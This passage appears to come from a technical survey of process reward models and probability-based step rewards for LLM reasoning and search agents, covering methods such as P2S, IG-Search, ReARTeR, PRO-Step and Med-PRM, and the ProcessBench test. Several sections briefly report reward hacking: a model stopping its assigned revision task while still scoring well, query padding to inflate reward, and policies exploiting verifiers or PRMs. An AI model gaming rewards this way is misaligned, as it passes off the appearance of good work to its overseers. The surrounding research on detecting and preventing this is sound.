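The full version also clips very high and very low probabilities. The weighting is fairly gentle. The standard deviation of a probability can hardly exceed 0.5, so at $\omega = 2$, the top of the recommended range, the token with the most variable probability gets about 2.7 times the weight of one whose probability is constant.

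Xu and colleagues tested this on long answers, which RLPR and VeriFree had not done. On revising paragraphs of scientific papers, a model trained with their reward beat the untrained one in 57.8% of comparisons, against 54.3% with plain mean probability and 49.5% with mean log-probability. But the model sometimes stopped revising the paragraph and still earned high rewards. To prevent this, their method, DRO, discards a question's whole group of responses if they fail basic yes-or-no criteria, and it trains only on questions where the probabilities vary enough. With both additions, the win rate was 63.7%.

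*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about logarithms. In its tests, log-probability rewards worked for both short and long answers, while every alternative failed in at least one setting. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since the probability of a whole long answer is close to zero whatever the reasoning, but the mean probability of its tokens is not. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses the log-probability. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) handles answers worded differently from the reference by measuring how probable the reference becomes given the model's own answer.

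### Dividing the gain among steps

All of these rewards score the whole chain. The simplest way to score a step is to measure the answer's probability before and after it. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, define the gain from step $h_k$ as

$$C_k = \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_k) - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_{k-1})$$

The gains add up to the total change in log-probability between no reasoning and the complete chain, so this divides a whole-answer reward among the steps. By Bayes' rule the gain also equals

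$$C_k = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(h_k \mid x, y^*, h_{<k})}{\pi_\theta(h_k \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

A step therefore scores well if the model is more likely to write it when given the answer. Yoon and colleagues use this to prove that steps written by a model given the answer have an average gain of zero or more. They treat such steps as sound reasoning, which is a big assumption, because a model given the answer can also write a bad justification for it.

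In the mathematics tests, chains with right answers had a larger share of positive steps than chains with wrong ones. Among chains with right answers, the share was larger when GPT-5 judged the reasoning coherent. Training on the gains raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks from 49.6% to 52.6%. However, 2.7 of those 3 points came from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME.

### P2S

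*P2S* (short for Probabilistic Process Supervision) scores steps against a whole reference chain instead of only the answer. Nobody has to write the reference chain. For each question, the procedure is:

1. The policy model reads the question and the reference answer and writes several chains that lead to it.
2. A filter drops chains in the wrong format and keeps the one whose reasoning makes the reference answer most probable. This is the reference chain.
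3. The policy model answers the question four times without seeing the answer, and a program cuts each chain into steps of equal length.
4. The policy model scores each step by how much the chain up to that point raises the probability of the rest of the reference chain.
5. A weighted average of the step scores gives one score for each chain.

The policy model writes new reference chains throughout training, so they should improve as it does. If $p_i$ is the sampled chain up to step $z_i$, and $s_t$ is the reference chain from its step $t$ onwards, the step's score is

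$$r(z_i) = \max_t \Big[\log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, p_i) - \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, p_{\text{masked}})\Big]$$

Subtracting the second term, which uses a masked version of the sampled chain, removes credit for text that would have been probable anyway. Suppose replacing the masked text with the real text raises the log-probability of the reference chain's last two steps from −15 to −12, and that of the last step alone from −6 to −5. The gains are 3 and 1, so the score is 3. The final step of a sampled chain instead gets the log-probability of the reference answer as its score.

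Later steps get more weight, so that the policy model can explore or correct itself early on. With $m$ steps, the chain's score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, r(z_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-i}}$$

Taken literally, this gives the first three steps weights of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, and all later ones nearly 1.

The step scores are used only when all four chains fail, because the model can then learn little from outcome rewards. If any chain succeeds, all the well-formatted ones get their ordinary outcome rewards. A badly formatted chain gets −1. In the paper's example of two failed chains, one looks up the wrong dates and gets 0.12 for that step, while the other identifies the right entities and gets 0.87.

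The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic on Wikipedia passages, and on medical exam questions. The scores below are averages of the verdicts from Ma and colleagues' verifier, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

| Training | DROP | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.52 | 21.80 |
| None, with a chain-of-thought prompt | 47.73 | 22.87 |
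| Fine-tuning, then a reward for words shared with the reference | 68.40 | 22.38 |
| Trained verifier (General-Reasoner) | 66.50 | 21.28 |
| VeriFree | 63.33 | 22.17 |
| DRO | 66.70 | 20.94 |
| RLPR | 67.60 | 22.94 |
| P2S | 70.70 | 24.28 |

P2S scored highest on both. On the medical questions, though, it beat the untrained model with a chain-of-thought prompt by only 1.4 points, and most of the other methods scored below that baseline. A model this small may contain too little medical knowledge for better rewards to help much.

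The average also hides differences between the judges' scores. The verifier gave General-Reasoner's medical answers 27.45, while Claude gave them 19.18 and GPT-4o 17.20. The policy model had trained against that verifier, so it may have learned to exploit it. But the verifier also gave higher scores than the two large judges to models that had never trained against it. It gave the untrained model 27.00, compared with 19.20 from both large judges, and RLPR's model 26.92, compared with about 21. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the verifier scoring medical answers higher in general. Without the verifier, P2S would average 23.5 and the next best method, VeriFree, 21.8.

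The ablations on DROP are less favourable to step rewards than the main result:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full P2S | 70.70 |
| Step and outcome rewards added together | 69.89 |
| No step reward | 68.40 |
| Step reward with equal weights | 67.97 |
| Step reward with a randomly chosen reference chain | 66.21 |

Step rewards with a random reference chain or equal weights did worse than no step rewards. The result for equal weights is odd because the formula already makes the weights almost equal after the first few steps. Random variation between training runs could explain it, but all the runs used the same seed, so the size of that variation is unknown. Each test set had 2,000 questions, so sampling error alone gives each score a standard error of about one point.

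The gain on DROP persisted with a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 77.30 with the step reward and 74.41 without it. There are no results for larger models. P2S also produced longer responses, about 150 tokens compared with 60 without step rewards, so some of its advantage may come from writing more reasoning.

### Information gain for search agents

In a search system, the same idea can measure whether a query was useful. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, compare the answer's probability after the retrieved documents with its probability after random documents from other questions:

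$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid \text{real documents}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid \text{random documents}_j)$$

Here each log-probability is an average per answer token, and $N$ is 3. Random documents make a better baseline than an empty context because they keep the text about the same length. Three of the paper's cases show how the measure behaves:

| Question | Real documents | Random documents | Gain |
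|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the father of the father of modern experimental psychology? | −1.82 | −3.54 | 1.72 |
| What is the capital of France? | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.13 |
| When was the Eiffel Tower completed? | −0.42 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The Eiffel Tower query was good, but the documents mentioned both 1887 and 1889, which lowered the model's already high probability for the correct date. Liang and colleagues therefore set gains between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. They also multiply negative gains by 0.1 because full penalties trained the model to avoid searching.

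The reward goes only to the tokens of the query and is divided by the query's length. Without that division, the model earned more reward by padding its queries, and average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks fell from 43.0% to 40.8%. With the information-gain reward removed, accuracy was 40.3%. The best earlier method without step-level rewards scored 41.4%. These results are for a 3-billion-parameter model on short factual answers that a program can match exactly.

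The measure can undervalue a query that finds a necessary intermediate fact. The psychology query scored well partly because the passage on Wilhelm Wundt also named his father, Maximilian. A passage that identified only Wilhelm would have been just as necessary but might have barely raised the answer's probability.

Related work varies what the gain measures or how it is used. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) rewards evidence that reduces uncertainty about the meaning of the answer. With up to eight searches, its model reached 42.6% on HotpotQA, compared with 34.6% for Search-R1, an earlier search agent. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) applies information gain to tree-structured sampling of search attempts, and *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) applies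 it to training a student model.

### Unfamiliar routes and leaked answers

Suppose the reference chain for "Who died first, Mozart or Haydn?" gives both death dates and compares them. A sampled chain begins "Mozart died in 1791, and Haydn was still giving concerts in London in 1794." This settles the question without Haydn's death date. Yoon and colleagues' gain would give the step full credit because it makes "Mozart" more probable. P2S would probably give it less because it barely raises the probability of "Haydn died in 1809". The step could still match the conclusion at the end of the reference chain, but a short ending offers less log-probability to gain than a long one.

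The fallback rule limits the effect of this bias. If a chain reaches the right answer by an unfamiliar route, P2S uses the outcome rewards and ignores the reference chain. The bias matters when a chain starts well on an unfamiliar route but then goes wrong, and the other three chains also fail.

A step that leaks the answer is harder to handle. Suppose the policy model initially gives "Mozart" a probability of 0.5, and its first step is "The answer is Mozart", which raises the probability to 0.98. The gain is $\log(0.98/0.5) \approx 0.67$. All the later steps together can add at most 0.02, so the guess gets nearly all the credit, even though the later steps contain the dates that justify it.

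The policy model samples without access to the reference answer, so it can leak the answer only by guessing it. A wrong guess that lowers the probability of "Mozart" to 0.02 scores −3.22, and the average over right and wrong guesses is −1.27, so raw log-probability gains discourage blind guessing on this question. But if a method multiplied negative scores by 0.1, as IG-Search does for queries, the average would be about +0.18, and the method would reward guessing on average.

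The risk of rewarding a chain for merely stating the answer is greater when P2S builds the reference chain, because the model writing it has already been given the answer. The filter then keeps the chain that makes the answer most probable, which may be one that simply states it. *Dr. Free* (2026) partly addresses this problem in the selection of training questions. It rewards a question only to the extent that the full evidence makes the answer more probable than any of a set of shortcut contexts does. A similar baseline for reasoning steps would need a list of shortcuts, and stating the answer is not always a shortcut, since sound chains also end with it.

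Like continuation labels, these gains can reward a false step such as "Haydn died in 1799". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can favour a flawed chain in this way.

### A process reward without a separate PRM

These methods score steps without training a PRM. The policy model computes the scores itself, using the probability it assigns to the known answer or reference chain after each part of its reasoning. This takes little compute when the answer is short. IG-Search increased the time for each training update by about 6.4%.

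The methods differ in whether they reward individual steps or the whole chain. IG-Search gives each query its own reward, and one version of PACR gives each reasoning step its own reward. P2S averages its step scores into one reward for the chain, so good and bad steps in the same chain receive the same reward.

All of these methods need the reference answer to compute a score, so none can choose among sampled answers to a new question. An implicit PRM can, because it is a trained model that needs no reference. The probability gains could in principle serve as step labels for an ordinary PRM, replacing continuation labelling on questions where exact matching fails. Once trained, that PRM would not need the answer, but it would inherit any errors in the labels.

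## Checking steps against retrieved evidence

A PRM for a search system has to check the agent's reasoning and also whether its sentences match the documents it found. Information gain can't be used for the second check, because it only measures how much a search raised the probability of the known answer.

### Two judgements for each step

Take the question "In which city did the librettist of *The Magic Flute* die?" The librettist was Emanuel Schikaneder, who died in Vienna in 1812. The question has two hops, because the agent must first find the librettist and then find where he died. Suppose that it takes these steps:

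1. It searches for "famous opera Magic Flute". The passages describe Mozart's music and the first performance, but not who wrote the words.
2. It writes, "Mozart wrote the words as well as the music."
3. It searches for "where did Mozart die" and finds a passage that names Vienna.
4. It writes, "The librettist died in Vienna."

The answer is right only because Mozart and Schikaneder died in the same city.

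| Step | Sound, given the earlier steps? | Supported by the documents? | Do continuations reach "Vienna"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vague query | Poor choice | No claim to check | Often |
| 2. "Mozart wrote the words" | No | No | Nearly always |
| 3. Query about Mozart's death | Yes | No claim to check | Nearly always |
| 4. "The librettist died in Vienna" | Yes | The place of Mozart's death is, his authorship is not | Always |

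A PRM that checks only logic would accept step 4, because it follows from steps 2 and 3. Checking only attribution would miss faulty inferences. For example, the agent might correctly copy from the passages that Mozart died in 1791 and Schikaneder in 1812, then wrongly conclude that Schikaneder died first.

As with the false date for Haydn, a continuation label would reward step 2 although it is false and has no support.

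### Scoring a step by the answers that follow

Several systems nevertheless score a step by how often the agent goes on to reach the reference answer. The usual baseline is Search-R1, which is trained only on whether its final answers are correct. Its average exact match (the share of answers identical to the reference) ranges from under 20% to almost 48% in the papers below because they use different base models and benchmarks, so comparisons between papers mean little.

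*ReARTeR* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a PRM with a second model that explains low scores. Each step contains a sub-question, a decision about whether to search, any passage found and a thought. A step's continuation label $y_t$ is 1 if more than half of five sampled continuations reach the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

The PRM learns to predict $y_t$. Its 167,716 training examples came from one thousand questions. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the steps for questions that the original generator never answered correctly.

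The PRM was less accurate on early steps, so ReARTeR looks ahead and moves an early score $r_t$ towards the score of the next simulated step:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\,(r_{t+1} - r_t)$$

When answering, the agent samples three candidates for each step and keeps the best one if its score is above 0.5. Otherwise, the explanation model generates a critique and the agent rewrites the step. The explanation model learned from 769 examples, in which an explanation counted as good if the rewritten step got a higher PRM score than the original.

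With GPT-4o mini as the generator and GPT-4o judging the answers, ReARTeR averaged 53.2% over five datasets, compared with 48.5% for CR-Planner, an earlier system that also uses PRMs in its search. On the four datasets in the ablation, ReARTeR scored 47.2% with explanations, 44.1% when the agent received only the PRM's score before rewriting, and 43.0% without rewriting. Explanations therefore account for most of the benefit of rewriting.

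However, an explanation can raise the PRM's score without identifying the real mistake. In the example Sun and colleagues give, the model's output describes a sub-question about a prince's father as valid, then describes almost the same sub-question as not directly related to the original question.

ReasonRAG, the system in *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), also penalises long routes. If continuation $i$ reaches an answer with correctness $v_i$ after $n_i$ steps in total, the reward for the step is

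$$Q_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\, \alpha^{n_i}$$

where $v_i$ measures word overlap with the reference and $\alpha$ is at most 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a right answer counts for 0.81 after two steps and 0.59 after five. The discount discourages pointless searches, but it can also favour a lucky guess. An agent that assumed Mozart wrote the words and looked up only his death would earn more than one that first checked who the librettist was.

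GPT-4o explored the search trees, producing 13,289 pairs of better and worse steps from 4,603 questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better step in each pair relative to the worse one. It averaged 34.4% exact match on five benchmarks, compared with 32.8% for Search-R1, which had trained on 90,000 questions.

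Zhang and colleagues also trained their own agent on outcomes alone. The untrained agent scored 22.0%, and the trained agent scored 21.3% with about 5,000 questions and 32.0% with 10,000. This jump suggests that the smaller run had not trained properly, so the claim that step rewards need far less data rests on a weak comparison. GPT-4o's help doesn't explain the whole gain, since simply imitating the preferred steps gave only 23.9%.

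*TreePS-RAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the tree during reinforcement learning, with the current policy model writing every branch. As in OpenPRM's trees, the value $V(n)$ of a search turn $n$ is an average over the set $L(n)$ of finished chains that pass through it, in this case the share with a correct answer.

Training then needs an advantage, a number that shows how much better the turn did than expected. TreePS-RAG compares the turn with the whole tree and with the preceding turn $p(n)$:

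$$A(n) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|L(n)|}}\big[2V(n) - V(\text{root}) - V(p(n))\big]$$

Suppose an agent claims Mozart was the librettist and searches for the place of his death. All four chains through this turn give the correct answer, "Vienna", so the turn has a value of 1, while the tree and the preceding turn both have a value of 0.75. The advantage is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0.75 - 0.75) = 0.25$, so training reinforces the false claim.

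To keep the tree small, the method generates about eight turns at each depth and groups those that retrieved similar passages. It continues from one turn in each group. This favours queries that find different evidence, but the method does not check whether the agent read the evidence correctly.

The most controlled comparison trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 12,000 questions with every method. TreePS-RAG averaged 49.0% exact match over seven benchmarks, and Search-R1 averaged 47.7%. With the same tree but ordinary outcome rewards, the average was 46.7%, so the step advantages added about 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues report much larger leads for older Qwen2.5 models, but these are harder to interpret because the Search-R1 scores come from its original paper, which used different training data and a different number of samples.

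### Scoring a search by the documents it finds

*StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) scores each search against a list of documents known to contain the necessary facts. It starts from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions already split into parts, and uses GPT-4o to add sub-questions and search queries.

For each known document $i$, the method finds the most similar passage that the agent retrieves in the current turn. The gain $g_i$ is the amount by which this similarity beats the best one from earlier turns, or 0 if it does not. With $n$ known documents, the reward for the turn is

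$$r = \frac{g_1 + \dots + g_n}{n} - P$$

where $P$ is the share of this turn's documents that the agent has already seen. Suppose that the known documents for the example are an article on the opera's text and an article on Schikaneder. A good first query finds passages with similarities of 0.8 and 0.1, which earns 0.45. Repeating the query adds nothing new and brings back the same documents, so it earns −1. A search for Mozart's death might match both articles at 0.2. Only the second match improves on what the agent already has, so the query earns 0.05, even though it leads to the right answer.

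StepSearch can therefore detect the bad query that continuation labels miss. But the step reward does not depend on what the agent writes after reading the documents, so the agent could find the article on Schikaneder and still name Mozart. And because the similarity measure compares weighted word counts, an equally good source with different wording may receive little reward.

The 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, trained on 19,000 questions, averaged 29.6% exact match on four multi-hop benchmarks, compared with 23.9% for Search-R1. Wang and colleagues also reward correct answers and well-chosen search terms, so the document reward accounts for only part of this gain.

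### Comparing the logic of alternative steps

In *ProRAG* (Wang, Zhao and Dou, 2026), a tree search produces alternative next steps from the same point, and GPT-4o compares them and chooses the one with better logic. The researchers checked 50 of these choices by hand and agreed with 96% of them. They trained the PRM on 8,255 pairs from 728 questions.

The policy model first learns the required format, then trains on steps that the PRM scores highly, and finally goes through reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions. In the last stage, the rewards are

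$$r_t^{\text{step}} = \mathrm{PRM}(c_t, s_t) + \nu_1 f_t, \qquad r^{\text{out}} = \mathrm{F1}(\hat a, a^*) + \nu_2 f$$

where $c_t$ is everything before step $s_t$, F1 measures word overlap between the answer $\hat a$ and the reference $a^*$, and $f_t$ and $f$ are 1 if the step and the whole chain follow the required format. The method converts each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the average for a group of eight chains. Each step then gets the combined advantage

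$$A_t = A^{\text{out}} + \beta A_t^{\text{step}}$$

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and $\beta = 0.3$, ProRAG averaged 40.7% exact match on five benchmarks, compared with 38.5% for Search-R1. It did worse than Search-R1 on HotpotQA, one of its two training datasets. ProRAG's average fell to 38.3% at $\beta = 0$ and to 38.4% at $\beta = 0.9$, which gives the PRM more weight. Wang and colleagues attribute the second decline to errors in the PRM's scores.

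The results table also lists ReasonRAG at 34.5%, but its individual scores are identical to those in ReasonRAG's own paper, which used the older Qwen2.5 model. The six-point gap between ProRAG and ReasonRAG is therefore partly due to their different base models.

### PRO-Step

The search agent in *PRO-Step* learns from a PRM that checks both the reasoning and the evidence. The procedure has five stages:

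1. The policy model answers 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, 16 times each. Removing incomplete attempts leaves 31,728 trajectories with 109,664 steps.
2. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, reads each trajectory together with the reference answer. It writes a reason and a "good" or "bad" label for every step.
3. An 8-billion-parameter model learns to write the reasons and labels without seeing the reference answer. This is the generative PRM.
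4. The policy model builds search trees for 5,000 questions, and the PRM labels steps in them.
5. The policy model trains on pairs of better and worse steps that continue from the same point.

Under its instructions, the judge must mark a step as bad unless it makes a checkable contribution. It must count any claim that does not appear in the documents as a hallucination, and it must not fill gaps in the documents from its own knowledge. It must also mark an answer as bad if it was given without a successful search.

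PRO-Step departs from the first-error convention by also labeling the steps that follow an error. If the vague query about *The Magic Flute* finds nothing useful, the agent can search for "Magic Flute librettist" instead, and the judge should label that new query as good. Discarding everything after the first error would remove such recoveries from the training data.

The PRM checks each step's logic and evidence but gives the step only one label, so only the PRM's written reason can show which check failed.

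#### How the PRM changes the preferences

The tree search still uses final answers. A finished chain of depth $d$ earns its F1 score multiplied by $0.9^d$. If $\bar Q(s)$ is the average value passed back to step $s$ and $\hat r(s)$ is the PRM's label for it (1 or 0), the step's total value is

$$V(s) = \bar Q(s) + 0.3\,\hat r(s)$$

Suppose the false claim that Mozart wrote the words leads to "Vienna" at depth 3, and the correct claim that Schikaneder did leads there at depth 4. If only the final answers count, the false claim has a value of 0.73 and the correct one 0.66, so the false claim ranks higher. Adding 0.3 for the correct claim raises its value to 0.96 and puts it first.

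However, a filter keeps only pairs in which the better step leads to an F1 score at least 0.2 higher than the worse step does. Both claims lead to "Vienna", so the filter would probably discard this pair. The filter reduced the training set from 39,578 pairs to 15,877 with almost no effect on average exact match, which was 34.7% without it. But exact match would not show whether the extra pairs made the reasoning more honest.

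#### Results and the PRM's own share

The table shows exact-match scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy model. The average covers five benchmarks. In the version without the PRM, preference pairs come from final answers alone.

| System | Average | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 32.0 | 34.9 | 13.0 |
| ReasonRAG | 32.6 | 39.8 | 10.6 |
| PRO-Step without the PRM | 32.7 | 41.4 | 12.3 |
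| StepSearch | 33.2 | 40.4 | 13.8 |
| PRO-Step | 34.5 | 44.1 | 12.5 |

PRO-Step leads Search-R1 by 2.5 points, of which about 1.8 come from the PRM and 0.7 from the rest of the method. Most of this lead comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the average lead on the other four benchmarks is only 0.8 points. PRO-Step's lead over StepSearch has a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 3.0 points.

The PRM's share is also uncertain because it depends on the weight in the value formula. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced the average to 31.4%, below the version without a PRM, while a weight of 1.0 gave 33.4%. There is no obvious reason for the average to fall and then rise, so training runs may vary by about as much as the PRM appears to add. The confidence intervals do not include variation between runs because they reflect only differences between questions.

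The PRM seems to have a larger effect on the reasoning. In a sample of 1,500 questions, 40.3% of correct answers had at least one flawed intermediate step when the agent trained without the PRM, compared with 26.8% when it trained with the PRM. ReasonRAG had the lowest rate, 21.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant and ReasonRAG answered fewer questions correctly. QwQ-32B judged these steps using the same instructions it had used to label the PRM's training data, so the test partly measures how well PRO-Step learned to produce steps that QwQ-32B rates highly.

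#### The label audit

Besides the human check, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel 500 steps using the same instructions. The two models agreed on 80.6%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61.

| Type of step | Steps | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning without a search or an answer | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

For steps that contained only reasoning, agreement was hardly better than chance. These steps make up only 0.5% of the training data, since the agent usually reasons in the same step as it searches or answers. They would be more common in legal or medical chains, where paragraphs of argument may separate two searches.

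#### Existing PRMs against majority voting

To test whether search tasks need their own PRM, the researchers sampled 128 trajectories for each of 500 questions from three datasets. They then compared majority voting with voting weighted by each trajectory's minimum step score. The table gives the F1 score of the chosen answers.

| Selection rule | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
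| Majority voting | 49.2 | 54.6 | 43.9 |
| Weighted by VersaPRM | 49.5 | 53.9 | 43.4 |
| Weighted by PRO-Step's PRM | 50.8 | 59.5 | 46.5 |

VersaPRM's votes made almost no difference. With best-of-N, both VersaPRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM got worse as the number of samples grew and often fell below majority voting. The researchers explain that these PRMs score chains for coherence, so plausible fabrications score highly, and a larger pool contains more of them. PRO-Step's PRM improved results most on HotpotQA, which supplied some of its training questions, but it also improved them on the two datasets that supplied none.

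#### Recovering from a failed search

Keeping steps after an error should help most when the first search fails. On the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions where the agent found a listed evidence passage only in a later search, PRO-Step answered 52.8% correctly and Search-R1 answered 47.4%. But PRO-Step's lead was larger, at 12.1 points, when the first search succeeded, so better recovery cannot be the main reason for its advantage on this dataset. The comparison is rough because each agent failed on a different set of questions.

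PRO-Step's written reasons were less useful as training data than ReARTeR's explanations were at test time. The researchers showed the policy model the PRM's criticism of its failed attempts, let it rewrite those attempts, and added the rewrites to the preference pairs. The training statistics improved, but average exact match fell from 34.5% to 23.8%. The rewritten steps contained comments on criticism that the policy model never receives when it answers new questions.

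### Medical guidelines as evidence

A medical PRM can look up evidence even when the policy model answers from memory. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) retrieves clinical guidelines and literature, which the PRM uses to verify each step of an answer to a clinical question.

An independent test suggests that the published Med-PRM model rejects too many correct steps. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into medical reasoning chains and had 86 physicians review the labels. Med-PRM caught 83.8% of the wrong steps, but the average of its F1 scores for wrong and correct steps was only 56.1. About a third of the steps in the chains with inserted errors are wrong, so these figures imply that Med-PRM also rejected more than half of the correct steps in those chains. The task description mentions only the question and the chain as input, so Med-PRM may not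 have had the documents it normally uses.

The training method does not inevitably cause the false alarms. An 8-billion-parameter PRM trained with Med-PRM's objective on the benchmark's own training questions accepted 95.2% of correct steps and caught 75.7% of wrong ones. It had an advantage, because its training data contained the same kinds of inserted error as the test.

A medical PRM has to check some claims against the literature and others against the patient's record. One of the test chains includes an invented result for AFP, a blood marker for some tumours, and uses it in later steps, but still reaches the right diagnosis, immature teratoma. A guideline might confirm what such a result would mean, but only the patient's case notes can show that there was no such result.

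Other medical systems check steps in different ways. *FaithMed* uses rubrics curated by clinicians and combines the step rewards with rewards for the final answer. *C-MIG* (2026) applies information gain to the search and to the agent's later refinement of the evidence. *Beyond Outcome Verification* replaces the learned judge with fixed rules in one narrow task, assessing the risk of bias in medical studies. Guidelines for this task define the criteria and the order of decisions, so a program can check each step, but few diagnoses follow such a fixed path. The paper reports F1 scores up to 6.5% higher than with rewards for the final answer alone.

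### When the source is missing or wrong

Missing evidence is common even on standard benchmarks. The counts in *PRO-Step* imply that for about two-fifths of the HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, none of the agent's searches returned a passage listed as evidence. The agent may have written a bad query, the search engine may have ranked the passage too low, or another document may have contained the same fact.

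A PRM that marks a step as wrong whenever the retrieved documents don't support it will reject some true statements. Under PRO-Step's instructions, "Schikaneder wrote the libretto" is bad if the agent remembers it correctly but the search returned only articles about Mozart. In REVEAL, about half of the unsupported steps that the researchers examined were true. Rejecting unsupported steps makes sense if every claim must have a source, but it measures accuracy poorly. REVEAL labels contradicted and unsupported steps separately, which a binary label can't do. With a third label for unsupported steps, a PRM could trigger another search instead of marking the step as false.

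A wrong source is harder to detect. Suppose an article names Mozart as the librettist. The agent repeats the claim, the PRM finds it in the document, and the step passes both checks. A correct statement from memory would fail because the document contradicts it. During training, a reference answer can expose some of these errors, which is a good reason to keep rewarding final answers as well as steps. It would not expose this one, because Mozart and the actual librettist both died in Vienna and the final answer would still match. This check is also unavailable for new questions, which have no reference answer.

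Sources also go out of date. Wang and colleagues searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, as did the PRO-Step researchers. A PRM that relies on this copy would reject a correct statement about a later change of prime minister.

In medicine, guidelines and drug information change as new studies appear. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) notes earlier reports that retrieval can make medical answers worse. It treats finding passages, selecting evidence and writing the response as separate stages, because an answer can go wrong at any of them. A model can also misapply the right guideline. In *CARE-RAG*, Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025) study this problem with guidelines for Written Exposure Therapy, a treatment for trauma, and argue that developers should test the reasoning as rigorously as the retrieval.

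Letting the verifier run its own searches could help with missing evidence. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises medical verifiers such as Med-PRM for relying on one set of retrieved documents for the whole evaluation. If those documents cover the diagnosis but not the drug in step 6, the verifier has nothing to check that step against. With a search tool, it can look up the drug, but it can also find a source that repeats the same mistake. A second source is therefore useful only if its claim does not come from the first.

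## How process reward models are tested

Researchers test PRMs in three ways. In an error-finding test, the PRM tries to find the first wrong step in a reasoning chain, and researchers compare its choice with the step people marked. In an answer-choice test, usually best-of-N, the PRM picks one of several responses and is judged only on that response's final answer. In a training test, researchers train a policy model using the PRM's scores as rewards and measure how much the model improves.

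### Why a good result on one test may not carry over

Suppose a policy model answers "Who died first, Mozart or Haydn?" twice. Chain A gives a false date for Haydn but ends with the right answer. Chain B gives both dates correctly and then concludes that Haydn died first. Two imaginary PRMs rate each chain by its lowest step score:

| PRM | Chain A (false date, right answer) | Chain B (right dates, wrong answer) | Errors found | Chance of choosing the right answer |
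|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 of 2 | 50% |
| Tolerant | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 100% |

The strict PRM scores both chains correctly, but the scores tie, so the choice between them is random. The tolerant PRM does not penalize the false date and selects the right answer every time.

Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM for MedPRMBench, their medical benchmark. It located the first error exactly in 89.0% of the flawed chains. But when it was used alone to choose among 64 responses to medical exam questions, it did worse than majority voting in five of six settings. Weighting the votes by its scores beat majority voting in all six, by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points. The PRM had learned from errors that the researchers inserted, while the 64 responses contained the policy models' own mistakes, which may explain part of the difference.

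How well a PRM works as a training reward is harder to predict from either of the other tests, because the policy model learns from the scores and begins to write chains unlike those in any test set. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, the unsupervised PRM and one trained on human labels did equally well at choosing among eight solutions, but in training, policy models exploited the one trained on human labels more often and more severely.

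### ProcessBench

The usual error-finding test in mathematics is *ProcessBench*. It has 3,400 solutions: 400 to grade-school problems from GSM8K, 1,000 to harder problems from MATH, and 1,000 each to still harder problems from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and one of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, regrouped the text into paragraphs of similar size. The PRM has to give the number of the first paragraph that contains an error, or −1 if there is none.

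Three annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics checked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. A solution stayed in the set only if three annotators agreed, so those that remain are probably more clear-cut than the ones PRMs score in practice. The annotators could consult a reference solution, unlike the labellers for PRM800K, because many of them hesitated when they did not know how to solve the problem themselves.

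The score combines two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions for which the PRM names exactly the right paragraph, and the other is the share of flawless solutions that it accepts. If these are $a$ and $b$, the score is their harmonic mean, which the benchmark calls F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A PRM with 80% on flawless solutions and 60% on flawed ones gets

$$\frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.60}{0.80 + 0.60} = \frac{0.96}{1.40} \approx 0.686$$

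or 68.6, slightly below the ordinary mean of 70. The difference grows as the two accuracies move apart. A PRM that accepts everything has accuracies of 100% and 0%, so its ordinary mean would be 50, but its F1 is 0. The formula can't tell which accuracy is the low one, though. A PRM that finds 80% of the errors and rejects 40% of flawless solutions also gets 68.6, and it would be a much more annoying tool for a doctor or lawyer to use.

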